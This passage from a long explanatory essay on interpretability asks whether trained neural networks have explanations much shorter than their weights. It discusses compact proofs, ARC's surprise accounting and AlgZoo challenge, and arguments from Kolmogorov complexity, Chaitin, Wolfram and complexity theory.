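The second proof saves work by checking simpler inputs. To cover 20, 7, 45, 12, it checks inputs that keep the largest number, 45, and the last number, 12, but fill the other positions with a single repeated number, such as 20, 20, 45, 12 and 7, 7, 45, 12. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that gets all these simpler inputs right must also get the mixed one right. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case within that group.

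Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies. They measured how much understanding each one used by counting the quantities that a prover still has to read from the network after accepting the explanation's assumptions. Brute force left about a billion, the second proof about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer quantities to read. They couldn't shorten the copying step much, and it was also the part they understood least.

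The shorter proofs also gave looser guarantees. Unlike an ablation, a proof has to allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts of the network could have. How much this loosens the guarantee depends partly on the prover's skill. At one point the researchers need the lowest possible value of a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. Adding the lowest value of each term is safe but can give too low an estimate, because the two terms may reach their lowest values at different values of that number. Without a trick that tightens this estimate, the third proof's guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the network and the explanation are the same and the proof is about as long.

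A harder problem is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention depends on a product of several weight matrices, each of which is a very simple matrix plus a small error. The errors don't build up in the actual network, but a prover who doesn't multiply the matrices out has to allow for the possibility that they do, which makes the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

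This would be a serious problem for a bag of heuristics. Suppose an explanation of Llama3-8B's addition was off by 0.01 on each of the 3,200 neurons' votes. If all the errors favoured the same wrong answer, they would add up to 32, far more than the right answer's likely lead. If they were independent, they would typically add up to about 0.6. A total near 0.6 is much more plausible, but a proof has to assume 32 unless the prover can rule it out.

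### Two accounts of the same networks

Proofs have helped to settle a dispute about how some networks work. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. The network is given two rearrangements and has to identify the single one that matches their combined effect. Clock arithmetic is a simpler task of the same kind, in which the rearrangements are turns of the dial.

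Two teams had explained such networks differently. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron checks whether the result belongs to a certain set, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in all their networks fit both descriptions, but neither description fully explains how the neurons work together. The first leaves the multiplication itself unexplained, and the second allows many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. When Wu and colleagues based a proof on the second description, they had to assume the worst weights it allows, and the guarantee was 0% for every one of their 100 networks. Like the second description,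 the labels on Llama3-8B's neurons are incomplete, since they give the condition for each neuron but not the strengths.

Their own account adds that the neurons come in families. In the simplest case, a family is built on five evenly spaced points and has one neuron for every ordered pair of points, 25 in all. Each rearrangement swaps the points among themselves, so the family is highly symmetrical. An idealised network made of such families gives the right answer the same lead on every input, so one run is enough to check it. The proof then compares this lead with the largest amount by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the lead is larger, the real network must also be right.

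For 45 of the 100 networks, this proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. This small saving would grow with the number of possible rearrangements.

The guarantee was again 0% for about half the networks. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found 45 that really depart from the account, for example because a family lacks some of its pairs. Without the failed proofs, they might have assumed that one explanation fitted all 100.

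Stander and colleagues cited interventions on the network as evidence for their account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that account can't be true. *Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, and here they were clearly a stricter test than interventions.

A low guarantee is hard to interpret, though, because it may only reflect a clumsy proof. Wu and colleagues point out that the set-based account contains real insights despite its score of 0%, and that a more careful prover might have got a better guarantee from it. A high guarantee from a short proof is still strong evidence for an explanation.

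### Counting surprise

ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs won't work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling out hidden interactions is often impossible in practice. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although we would expect this if the digits behave like random ones.

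ARC would accept that kind of reasoning about networks. In its heuristic explanations, ARC assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and the conclusion can be revised if more turns up. "Heuristic" here has nothing to do with the heuristics inside a network. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

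To score such an explanation, ARC uses surprise accounting:

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise that remains once it is given
```

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an event with probability 1/4 carries two. The first term counts the facts about the network that an explanation relies on but doesn't account for. The second measures how unexpected the network's behaviour still is. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but they can be added because both are in bits.

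ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 input settings. With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so it takes one bit to specify, and the total is 256 bits.

The first useful observation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE if at least one of its two inputs is TRUE. Recording this takes one bit, since it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE output now carries only 0.415 bits of surprise.

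Next, one can compare the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate. Further in, either both halves have one or neither does. Checking all 15 places takes 15 bits. This pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.

Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes another 7 bits. Together with the NOT gates, this swap makes the lower half the exact negation of the upper half, so no surprise remains.

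| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| And the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| And the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third line is barely an improvement on the second. Someone who found only the pattern of NOT gates would have a longer explanation than before with almost no benefit, and might well conclude that the circuit can't be explained in much less than 107 bits. The pattern becomes useful only when combined with the next one. The labels on arithmetic neurons could likewise describe something real but account for little until someone finds how they fit together.

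ARC accepts a look-up table as an explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, because no other explanation has a lower total under this scoring. If the network generalises, an explanation that uses the general pattern should have a lower total than the table.

It's rarely obvious whether a better explanation exists, so ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Picking one option out of 1,024, for example, is 10 bits of selection. If the surprise is no greater than the selection, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. The 23-bit explanation covers all of these steps, so there is nothing more to find unless the random choices happened to form some further pattern.

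These counts depend on which alternatives are assumed. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if AND was the only alternative and equally likely. It's easy to list the alternatives for a gate, but it isn't clear what else a neuron in Llama3-8B might have been, and different answers would give different totals.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, and challenged other researchers to explain them. ARC has done the most work on networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time, update a few neurons after each number and then output the position of the second-largest number.

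ARC defines an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which the researcher deduces from the weights without running the network on examples. A network is fully understood if the estimate's total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Fully understood? |
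|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network has to find the smaller of two numbers, x and y. Its answer depends on which of two scores is higher, and the difference between the scores always has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive but vary with the inputs. The plane of x and y divides into six wedges, and a and b are fixed within each.

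Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line where x equals y. There, the network is right as long as the correct one of a and b is larger. The other two wedges contain part of the line, so a and b must be almost equal. If a were larger than b by one part in 2,048, the network would judge 9.996 to be larger than 10. The weights do bring a and b about that close together, which implies an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. This is very near the rate that ARC measured. ARC's surprise count is:

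| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons into a standard form, which changes nothing | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which of a and b is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that a and b agree to one part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training probably had to make a and b nearly equal to reach this accuracy, so it plausibly used about 40 bits of selection as well. ARC therefore considers the network fully understood. ARC also checked the explanation by using it to write a perfect version of the network by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1.

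This explanation amounts to checking every wedge. That works for six wedges, but the number of regions like these can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and a list of them would soon take more bits than the network's weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimate was about as good as one from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. ARC again built a better version of the network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

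### Where the explanation of the third network breaks down

The 432-weight network is too big for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found five. Suppose the numbers so far are 3, 8 and 5. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest, which is 8, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum, which is 0. The other three hold a maximum minus the latest number:

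- With nothing left out, the maximum is 8, and 8 − 5 = 3.
- With the 8 left out, the maximum is 5, and 5 − 5 = 0.
- With the 3 left out, the maximum is 8, and 8 − 5 = 3.

The maximum changes only when the 8 is left out, so 8 must be the largest number. The maximum of the remaining numbers is 5, which is the second largest. A network that computed, for each of the ten positions, the maximum leaving out that position could do the whole task. ARC built one by hand with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy.

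But the trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be a copy of this design. ARC describes three problems. Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many others, so they can't be studied a few at a time. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one. The five descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons become more complicated.

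As a result, ARC can't deduce from the weights that the accuracy is 95.3%. The handmade network shows one way to do the task, as the school method does for addition, but it doesn't explain the trained network's mistakes.

ARC's challenge is to estimate this accuracy at least as well as random sampling with the same computing budget. Sampling is hard to beat because running the network on 10,000 random lists takes only about 30 million multiplications and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that it would consider success a major research breakthrough, and that fully understanding the network would be harder still.

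Two readers made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activity of four neurons, including three of ARC's five. The formula uses only the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader derived it from the neurons' behaviour and could only partly explain how the weights produce it. The formula also leaves out most of the other neurons.

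The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the network as a whole. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy. But when he set every number in the list except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the mistakes come from the smaller numbers interfering. He also found that the network's state moves along a spiral over time, so its angle encodes how long ago a number arrived. A second, smaller signal distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second largest does. The mechanism closely resembles the clock algorithm, but his notes are informal and unreviewed.

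Keane was then asked to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He replied by reducing the network's work to a set of matrices, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can have. There are 90 such pairs, so the description would be long if it had to list each matrix separately. However, two or three directions account for most of the matrices' effect on the output, which suggests that the matrices have a good deal in common. The analysis covers only lists in which the other eight numbers are zero, where the network makes no mistakes, so it leaves out whatever causes the 4.7% error rate on ordinary lists.

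As of October 2026, no solution to the challenge appears to have been published. The closest later work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives a method that beats sampling, but on networks with very many neurons per layer and random, untrained weights. Such networks have no learned structure, so assuming that there is none works well. The 432-weight network is harder because it is both small and trained.

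### Irreducible, or not yet explained

One could take AlgZoo as evidence that even small networks can lack a short explanation. ARC explained a network with 10 weights, more or less explained one with 32, and failed to explain one with 432, although the task is trivial to program. Llama3-8B is nearly 20 million times larger than the 432-weight network. The noise problem supports the same reading. If there is no short reason why small errors don't build up, a complete explanation of a large network might have to work through them one at a time.

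The failures don't establish this, because there may be a shorter explanation that nobody has found. Calling the network irreducible means claiming that no adequate explanation is much shorter than its 432 weights, which take about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. Nobody has counted the bits in ARC's partial explanation or in either reader's, so we don't know how they compare.

ARC's test also compares an explanation with the selection that training used, not with the size of the network, so it doesn't measure irreducibility. An explanation a tenth as long as the network could still fail if training used fewer bits of selection than the explanation contains. If training had filled nearly all the weights with unrelated facts, an explanation could pass despite being as long as the network. Both the test and the compact proofs concern a network's overall accuracy, and an explanation that predicts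 which lists the network gets wrong might have to be longer.

There is better evidence that the methods are young. In the circuit of gates, one more observation cut the total from 107 bits to 23. In the networks that combine rearrangements, a better description of the same neurons raised the guarantee from 0% to over 95% in 45 cases. Both times, an earlier attempt had missed the short explanation. Two readers working in their spare time found regularities in the 432-weight network that ARC's post doesn't mention. ARC itself says the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models.

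These examples are somewhat favourable, though, because ARC's author designed the circuit to have a short explanation and the rearrangement task is exactly symmetrical. A network trained on ordinary text may have much less structure to discover. Any failure to find a short explanation could also be blamed on the methods being young, so it would help to know what result would count against that defence.

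AlgZoo offers one possible test. ARC has released five more networks that have the same design and task as the 432-weight one but were trained from different starting points. If the 11 unexplained neurons follow the same pattern in all of them, one description of that pattern would explain much of each network. If they differ in ways that nobody can predict from the task or the training, each network would need its own long list of details, and the case for irreducibility would be considerably stronger.

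## Arguments that a short explanation need not exist

In a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann raised the idea that some systems have no short explanation. He started from a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that for any behaviour someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of simplified neurons can carry it out. The reverse also holds, because describing the network describes what it does. The result doesn't establish which description is shorter.

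Von Neumann's example was the ability to recognise triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to describe. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides or are only a patch of shading, and covering each of these makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two things look alike. He thought the simplest way to say what counts as a visual analogy might be to describe the connections of the visual brain. In very complicated cases, describing the network may therefore be the shortest way to state the principle, though in simple cases a principle may be a convenient summary of the network.

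He offered this as a possibility, without proof, and said nobody could tell whether a verbal description would take thousands or millions of volumes. Even if he is right, his suggestion concerns only the smallest network that has the ability. A trained network may be much larger, with spare parts and duplicated rules that a description could leave out.

### Counting the short descriptions

A simple count shows that objects with no short description are very common. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven programs with fewer than three digits (including the empty one). So at least one of the eight strings has no program shorter than itself. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the same count for programs of any length:

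```
Strings of n bits:                              2^n
Programs more than k bits shorter than that:    2^(n−k) − 1
Share of strings that can have such a program:  less than 1 in 2^k
```

Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. A network's weights are also a string of bits, and if they were a typical one, no description of them would be noticeably shorter than the weights themselves.

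Rao also proves that an explanation must give the wrong output on at least one input if its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the network's by more than a fixed constant (the "complexity gap theorem"). This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation that was right on every input would itself be a program for the network's behaviour, so the shortest such program couldn't be longer than the explanation.

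The minimum the theorem sets is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour as the network, which can be far smaller than the size of the weights. Suppose a network had eight billion weights and did nothing except add numbers below 1,000 without mistakes. The Python program from the previous section would describe its behaviour perfectly in under 500 bits.

Another of Rao's results concerns functions whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. Such a function can be described by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and recording one output for each box. If the output never changes by more than the distance the inputs move, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, a function of two inputs between 0 and 1 needs 64 boxes, and a function of ten needs about 1.1 trillion. But these counts apply only to this crude method. The average of ten numbers also changes gradually,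 and it can be described in one line.

### The recipe for a network

Trained weights aren't typical strings, because a training program produced them. Anyone with the program, the data and the seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices) can rerun the training and get the same weights, if the software and hardware repeat their calculations exactly. Together these three things describe the network completely, so their combined length is an upper limit on its description length.

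For a toy task, this limit is low. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. One line of code can generate its training pairs, so the recipe consists almost entirely of the training program. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects. A hundred lines of 40 characters take 32,000 bits, if one treats the standard software library as part of the language. That is over 200 times shorter than the weights, and it would be just as short if nobody had discovered the rotation method. (The recipe saves nothing for AlgZoo's 432-weight network, whose weights take only about 14,000 bits.)

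The limit is useless for a language model. Llama3-8B's weights take about 128 billion bits, at 16 bits each. Developers train models of this size on trillions of tokens of text, and no short program generates that text. Even at one bit per token, the data would take many times as many bits as the weights. The recipe therefore doesn't help shorten the weights, though they may still be compressible in some other way.

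The recipe is also a poor explanation, even when it is short. It determines what the clock network answers for every pair of numbers, including any mistakes, but we can get those answers from it only by training the network and running it. It contains nothing about circles or angles. This contrast is central to Lillicrap and Kording's paper. Students can learn to understand the training code in a university course, but nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

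### A complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording also expect explanations to be long because a capable network has to store a lot of information about the world. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go, and they expect that any short list of rules for it would leave out many others that together matter a great deal.

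Everyday knowledge is even less regular. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle implies these facts, so each must be learned and stored. A network that stores facts about many such subjects should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

This is the most convincing of the general arguments, because it identifies where the length would come from. But it is better evidence that an explanation must be long than that it must be as long as the network. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of object, and suggest that people know more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. At 10 bytes per category, the total is 2.4 million bits, a tiny fraction of the bits in Llama3-8B's weights. At a megabyte per category, it is 240 billion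 bits, nearly twice as many as in the weights. These estimates differ too much for the argument to settle whether an explanation must be as long as the network.

A long list of facts can also be easy to use, because someone who wants to know how a model does arithmetic can skip the entries on other subjects. A network is harder to understand when its facts and procedures are so entangled that no part can be read separately.

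Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains have a simple summary like the one physics has for gases. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well without an account of every atom, but atoms are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique. Artificial neurons can be close to either extreme. In the clock network, most neurons roughly follow one formula with different settings, while nobody has found a comparable formula for most of the neurons in a language model. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone will ever understand a network trained on a complex task, and suggest that others could look for a proof that this is impossible.

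Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have since proved a result of this kind. Apart from small terms, it says:

```
log perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation
        ≥ complexity of the environment
```

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the right outputs. Its logarithm is the average number of bits needed to record the right output given the system's predictions. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the system's output probabilities to any desired precision. The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output.

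The inequality resembles the two-part code from Grünwald's tutorial. Someone with the explanation can work out the system's predictions, and then needs only a few more bits to specify the right output. The explanation and the extra bits together form a program for that output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the environment is complex and the system performs well, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

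The theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It measures the complexity of an output given its input, which can't be much greater than the length of the output, because a program can just print the output. An answer of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits. For answers of this length, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than 48,000 bits. A person could read that much in a few minutes, and it is over two million times shorter than Llama3-8B's weights. Applying the inequality to thousands of answers at once might raise the requirement, but the perplexity term would also grow with the number of answers. A real language model may well need a much longer explanation, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

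### Processes without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, bases his pessimism on computation instead of knowledge. His argument uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either black or white. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three colours, so a rule that gives the new colour for each one takes eight bits. These are the first rows that two such rules produce from a single black cell, with 1 for black:

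```
Rule 254           Rule 30

    1                  1
   111                111
  11111              11001
 1111111            1101111
111111111          110010001
```

Rule 254 has an obvious shortcut. The row gains one black cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it has 2,000,001 consecutive black cells. No similar formula is known for rule 30. As far as anyone knows, finding the colour of its middle cell after a million steps requires working through the steps. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its outcome than to run it.

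In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained networks rely on processes of this kind. To see inside them more easily, he replaces the network with a "rule array", a grid in which each cell uses one of two simple rules. Training starts with an arrangement of rules and repeatedly changes the rule at one randomly chosen cell, keeping each change unless it makes the result worse.

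This crude method works surprisingly well. In one experiment, the program found an array whose pattern dies out after exactly 30 steps. It took 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. The method also produced arrays that compute simple functions. Different runs gave different arrays, and most looked disordered. For a similar task, Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand, with a single cell using the second rule in the right spot, but random changes usually didn't find it.

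Wolfram concludes that training picks out a complicated process that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism step by step as an engineer would. He therefore thinks people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He adds that if people want to know in advance what a system will do, they have to restrict it to processes that have shortcuts, and he thinks it would then lose much of its power.

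A computationally irreducible system can still have a short description. Eight bits specify Rule 30, but there seems to be no shortcut for computing its later rows. Conversely, a table of a million coin tosses has no short description, but looking up any one toss takes a single step. So a computationally irreducible network may still have a short explanation of how it works, though that explanation would not let anyone predict the result without doing the calculation.

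The distinction matters less if an explanation must also save work. An inspector who wants to know whether a network ever does something harmful can't run it on every input, and a short rule wouldn't help if the inspector still had to apply it to every input. There is little work to save on a single input, because a model like Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, produces each token in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. The work becomes large because there are so many possible inputs, and because the steps add up when the model writes at length.

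Wolfram's experiments are weak evidence about the length of explanations, because he judges the arrays mostly by looking at pictures of them. The weights of the clock network would also look disordered to someone who didn't know about the waves. His training method also keeps any change that does no harm, so it doesn't remove clutter. When he started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change instead of a random one, he got an orderly, if slow, solution to a task like the 30-step one. The disorder therefore depends partly on how the array was trained.

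He built an array for a particular function by ordinary engineering methods, so that a reader could follow it step by step. It was considerably larger than the disordered arrays that training found. If understandable versions are typically longer, a network may have a short description that is still useless to a human reader.

Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible process contains some "pockets" that do have shortcuts. For example, there are shortcuts for predicting how a gas behaves, even though its molecules follow very complicated paths. But he doubts that the pockets in a trained network will concern the things people want to know. The waves in the arithmetic models look like pockets that do concern something people want to know.

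### When the explanation is longer than the rules

In the arguments so far, the explanation is at worst as long as the network, but Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, described a case in which it is longer. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), he first considers the hope that explaining a behaviour never takes more numbers than the model has. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, this would mean 175 billion numbers are enough to explain why "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output. No human could read such an explanation, but a computer might search for it while training the model.

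Christiano then gives a counterexample based on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. He estimates that these rules take about 200 bits to write down. Someone who runs the game from a random start may notice that two events tend to occur together, and this could be because a particular pattern of 250 cells causes both. Writing down that pattern takes 250 bits, more than the rules, and other regularities could depend on much larger patterns.

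He replies that a long explanation can still take little computation to find. His example is the glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders can cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance. A search that examines as many random cells as the game simulates should therefore find gliders about as soon as they appear in the game. The same reasoning limits how much large patterns can matter. A specific arrangement of 250 cells occurs by chance at about one starting position in 10^75, so only an extremely large game would contain enough copies to produce a regularity.

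From this, Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible and says he knows of no clear counterexample, but also no strong argument that it always holds. The glider example doesn't settle whether the conjecture holds for neural networks, because gliders arise by chance during each run, while training builds a network's structures over a very large number of steps. A search for those structures might have to repeat much of that work. He thinks a failure of the conjecture could point to an even deeper problem, because telling an AI system's good actions from its bad ones may be just as hard as finding an explanation.

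### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

The cost of the search is also the subject of Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They ask how hard it is to answer two precise questions about a network made of MLP layers:

- For a given input, is there a circuit with at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network?
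- Is there a circuit with at most u neurons that produces the same output on every input?

They prove that both questions are NP-hard, so no method can answer them for every network in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless a large class of hard problems can also be solved quickly, which few computer scientists expect.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. The hard problem is to determine whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. Ten people with 20 such pairs give a network of 32 neurons. A circuit of 12 neurons can do the job of the whole network exactly when four of the people all know one another (four neurons for the people, six for the pairs among them and the two extra ones). A quick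 way to find the smallest circuit would therefore also be a quick way to find such groups.

The problem remains hard under a similar assumption when the circuit is small, and the researchers report that finding approximate answers is also intractable. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by the same researchers, examines a wider range of questions. Many of them are just as hard, though some more modest ones are tractable.

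None of this rules out small circuits. In the example with 12 neurons, the circuit may exist but be hard to find. A large enough circuit always exists, since the whole network reproduces its own output.

The results also concern the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to search, including ones designed to encode a difficult puzzle, but trained networks could be easier. There are more than 10^400 ways to choose 200 neurons from a layer of roughly 14,000, yet Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit with high faithfulness just by ranking the neurons. Ranking doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, so even if a search like this finds only large circuits, a much smaller one may still exist.

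### Why nobody can prove that a network is irreducible

The counting argument guarantees that most strings have no short description. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, beyond a certain length, it is impossible to prove that a particular string, and therefore a particular network, has no description shorter than that length.

Suppose we choose axioms and rules of proof that prove only true statements. A program can go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one showing that some string can't be produced by any program of a million bits or fewer. It then prints that string and stops. The program only has to contain the axioms, a method of checking proofs and the number one million. Say this takes 10,000 bits.

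If there were such a proof, the program would find it and print the string. But then a 10,000-bit program would have produced a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out a proof for any number well above 10,000, and this limit is the same for every string, however long or disordered. Stronger axioms can raise the limit, but they also make the program longer.

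So nobody can use these axioms to prove that the 128 billion bits of Llama3-8B's weights can't be described in fewer than a million bits. For the same reason, however long people search for a shorter description, they can't prove that further searching is pointless.

A single short explanation of a network would refute the claim that the network has no short explanation, but nothing can prove that claim in full generality. More limited versions of it can still be tested.

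One way to show that no short explanation exists is to restrict the language explanations are written in. Chaitin's theorem is about programs of every kind, with no limit on how long they run. If an explanation has to take a fixed form or finish within a fixed number of steps, a computer can in principle try every explanation below a given length, because there are only finitely many. Wolfram did something similar for functions with three yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest arrays of AND and XOR gates that compute them. Some of these functions seem to need 15 gates. But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, so this works only for very small cases.

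Knowing how data was generated can also provide good evidence that it is incompressible. No one can prove that a table of a million coin tosses is incompressible, but if the coin was fair, the chance that the table can be shortened by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A network that has memorised the table is almost certainly irreducible, as long as its weights contain little else. Nobody has comparable evidence for a language model, because its training text is not random and nobody knows how much of it the weights retain.

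### Shorter explanations of less

The arguments that a short explanation need not exist mostly assume that an explanation has to cover everything the network does. Rao instead defines a function that gives the length of the shortest explanation whose error stays below a chosen level. This length never increases as the permitted error rises, and it may fall very steeply. In the previous section's example, ignoring the 5% of sums that the model gets wrong shortens the description from about 730,000 bits to under 500.

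But those mistakes are often what an inspector cares about most. Suzuki and Wang recommend instead explaining one kind of behaviour fully and leaving out the rest. Von Neumann already believed that every separate element of a behaviour can be described in words, and doubted only that describing all of them together is practical. However, someone has to choose the behaviour beforehand. If there are many behaviours and their explanations have little in common, explaining all of them may take as long as explaining the whole network.

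Training might also make explanations shorter by favouring simple solutions. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the sudden improvement seen in grokking usually comes with a fall in the network's complexity, measured by description length or similar quantities. This fits the clock network's switch from memorised answers to rotation, but Pythia-6.9B showed no sign of a similar change. A network that is simpler than a list of its training examples may also still be very complex.

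### Rules as the unit of explanation

A more direct response to the pessimistic arguments is to accept that networks consist of many rules and explain them in those terms. The LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* calls this the heuristics hypothesis. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a person can understand, such as "if the name is Michael Jordan, record that he is a basketball player". Later heuristics can use the results of earlier ones, so the idea is broader than a bag of rules that each contribute to the output in no particular order. A network could even plan ahead using such rules.

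The author suggests that interpretability researchers should look for heuristics first, and for features (the concepts that a network represents) only as their inputs and outputs. Several different lists of heuristics could be acceptable explanations of the same calculation, as long as they are accurate, complete and understandable and contain nothing unnecessary. The post distinguishes three levels of success:

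| Level | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| Weak | The heuristics behind the model's output on one input |
| Medium | The heuristics that the model uses for a whole type of task |
| Strong | Every heuristic in the model, and how they combine |

For the weak level, the author guesses that each input would involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, which other language models could help to sort. Labeling an arithmetic neuron takes roughly 20 bits. If each heuristic took the same, describing the heuristics for one input would take between 20,000 and 20 million bits. Llama3-8B's weights are thousands of times longer than even the higher figure. Many heuristics would need more than 20 bits, but the description could grow a lot and still be shorter than the weights.

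Some versions of the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis can't be wrong, because anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag is large enough. The testable part is whether people can understand the resulting rules. Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers would tend to find them even if they were only a small part of the mechanism.

The hypothesis also leaves the length of a full explanation open, because the heuristics listed for one input may not apply to the next. If every input used a million heuristics that no other input used, the lists for 6,400 inputs would be as long as Llama3-8B's weights. If most inputs drew on the same few million, the strong level would require a long explanation, but one far shorter than the network. The four arithmetic operators in Llama3-8B are somewhere in between, since roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons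 were unique to it. Researchers could measure this overlap more widely by listing the heuristics for one input after another and counting how many are new each time. If the count keeps falling towards zero, the full list will eventually stop growing. If it stays level over many thousands of varied inputs, the list will become as long as the weights, unless someone finds a pattern in the heuristics.

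## What irreducibility would mean for checking safety

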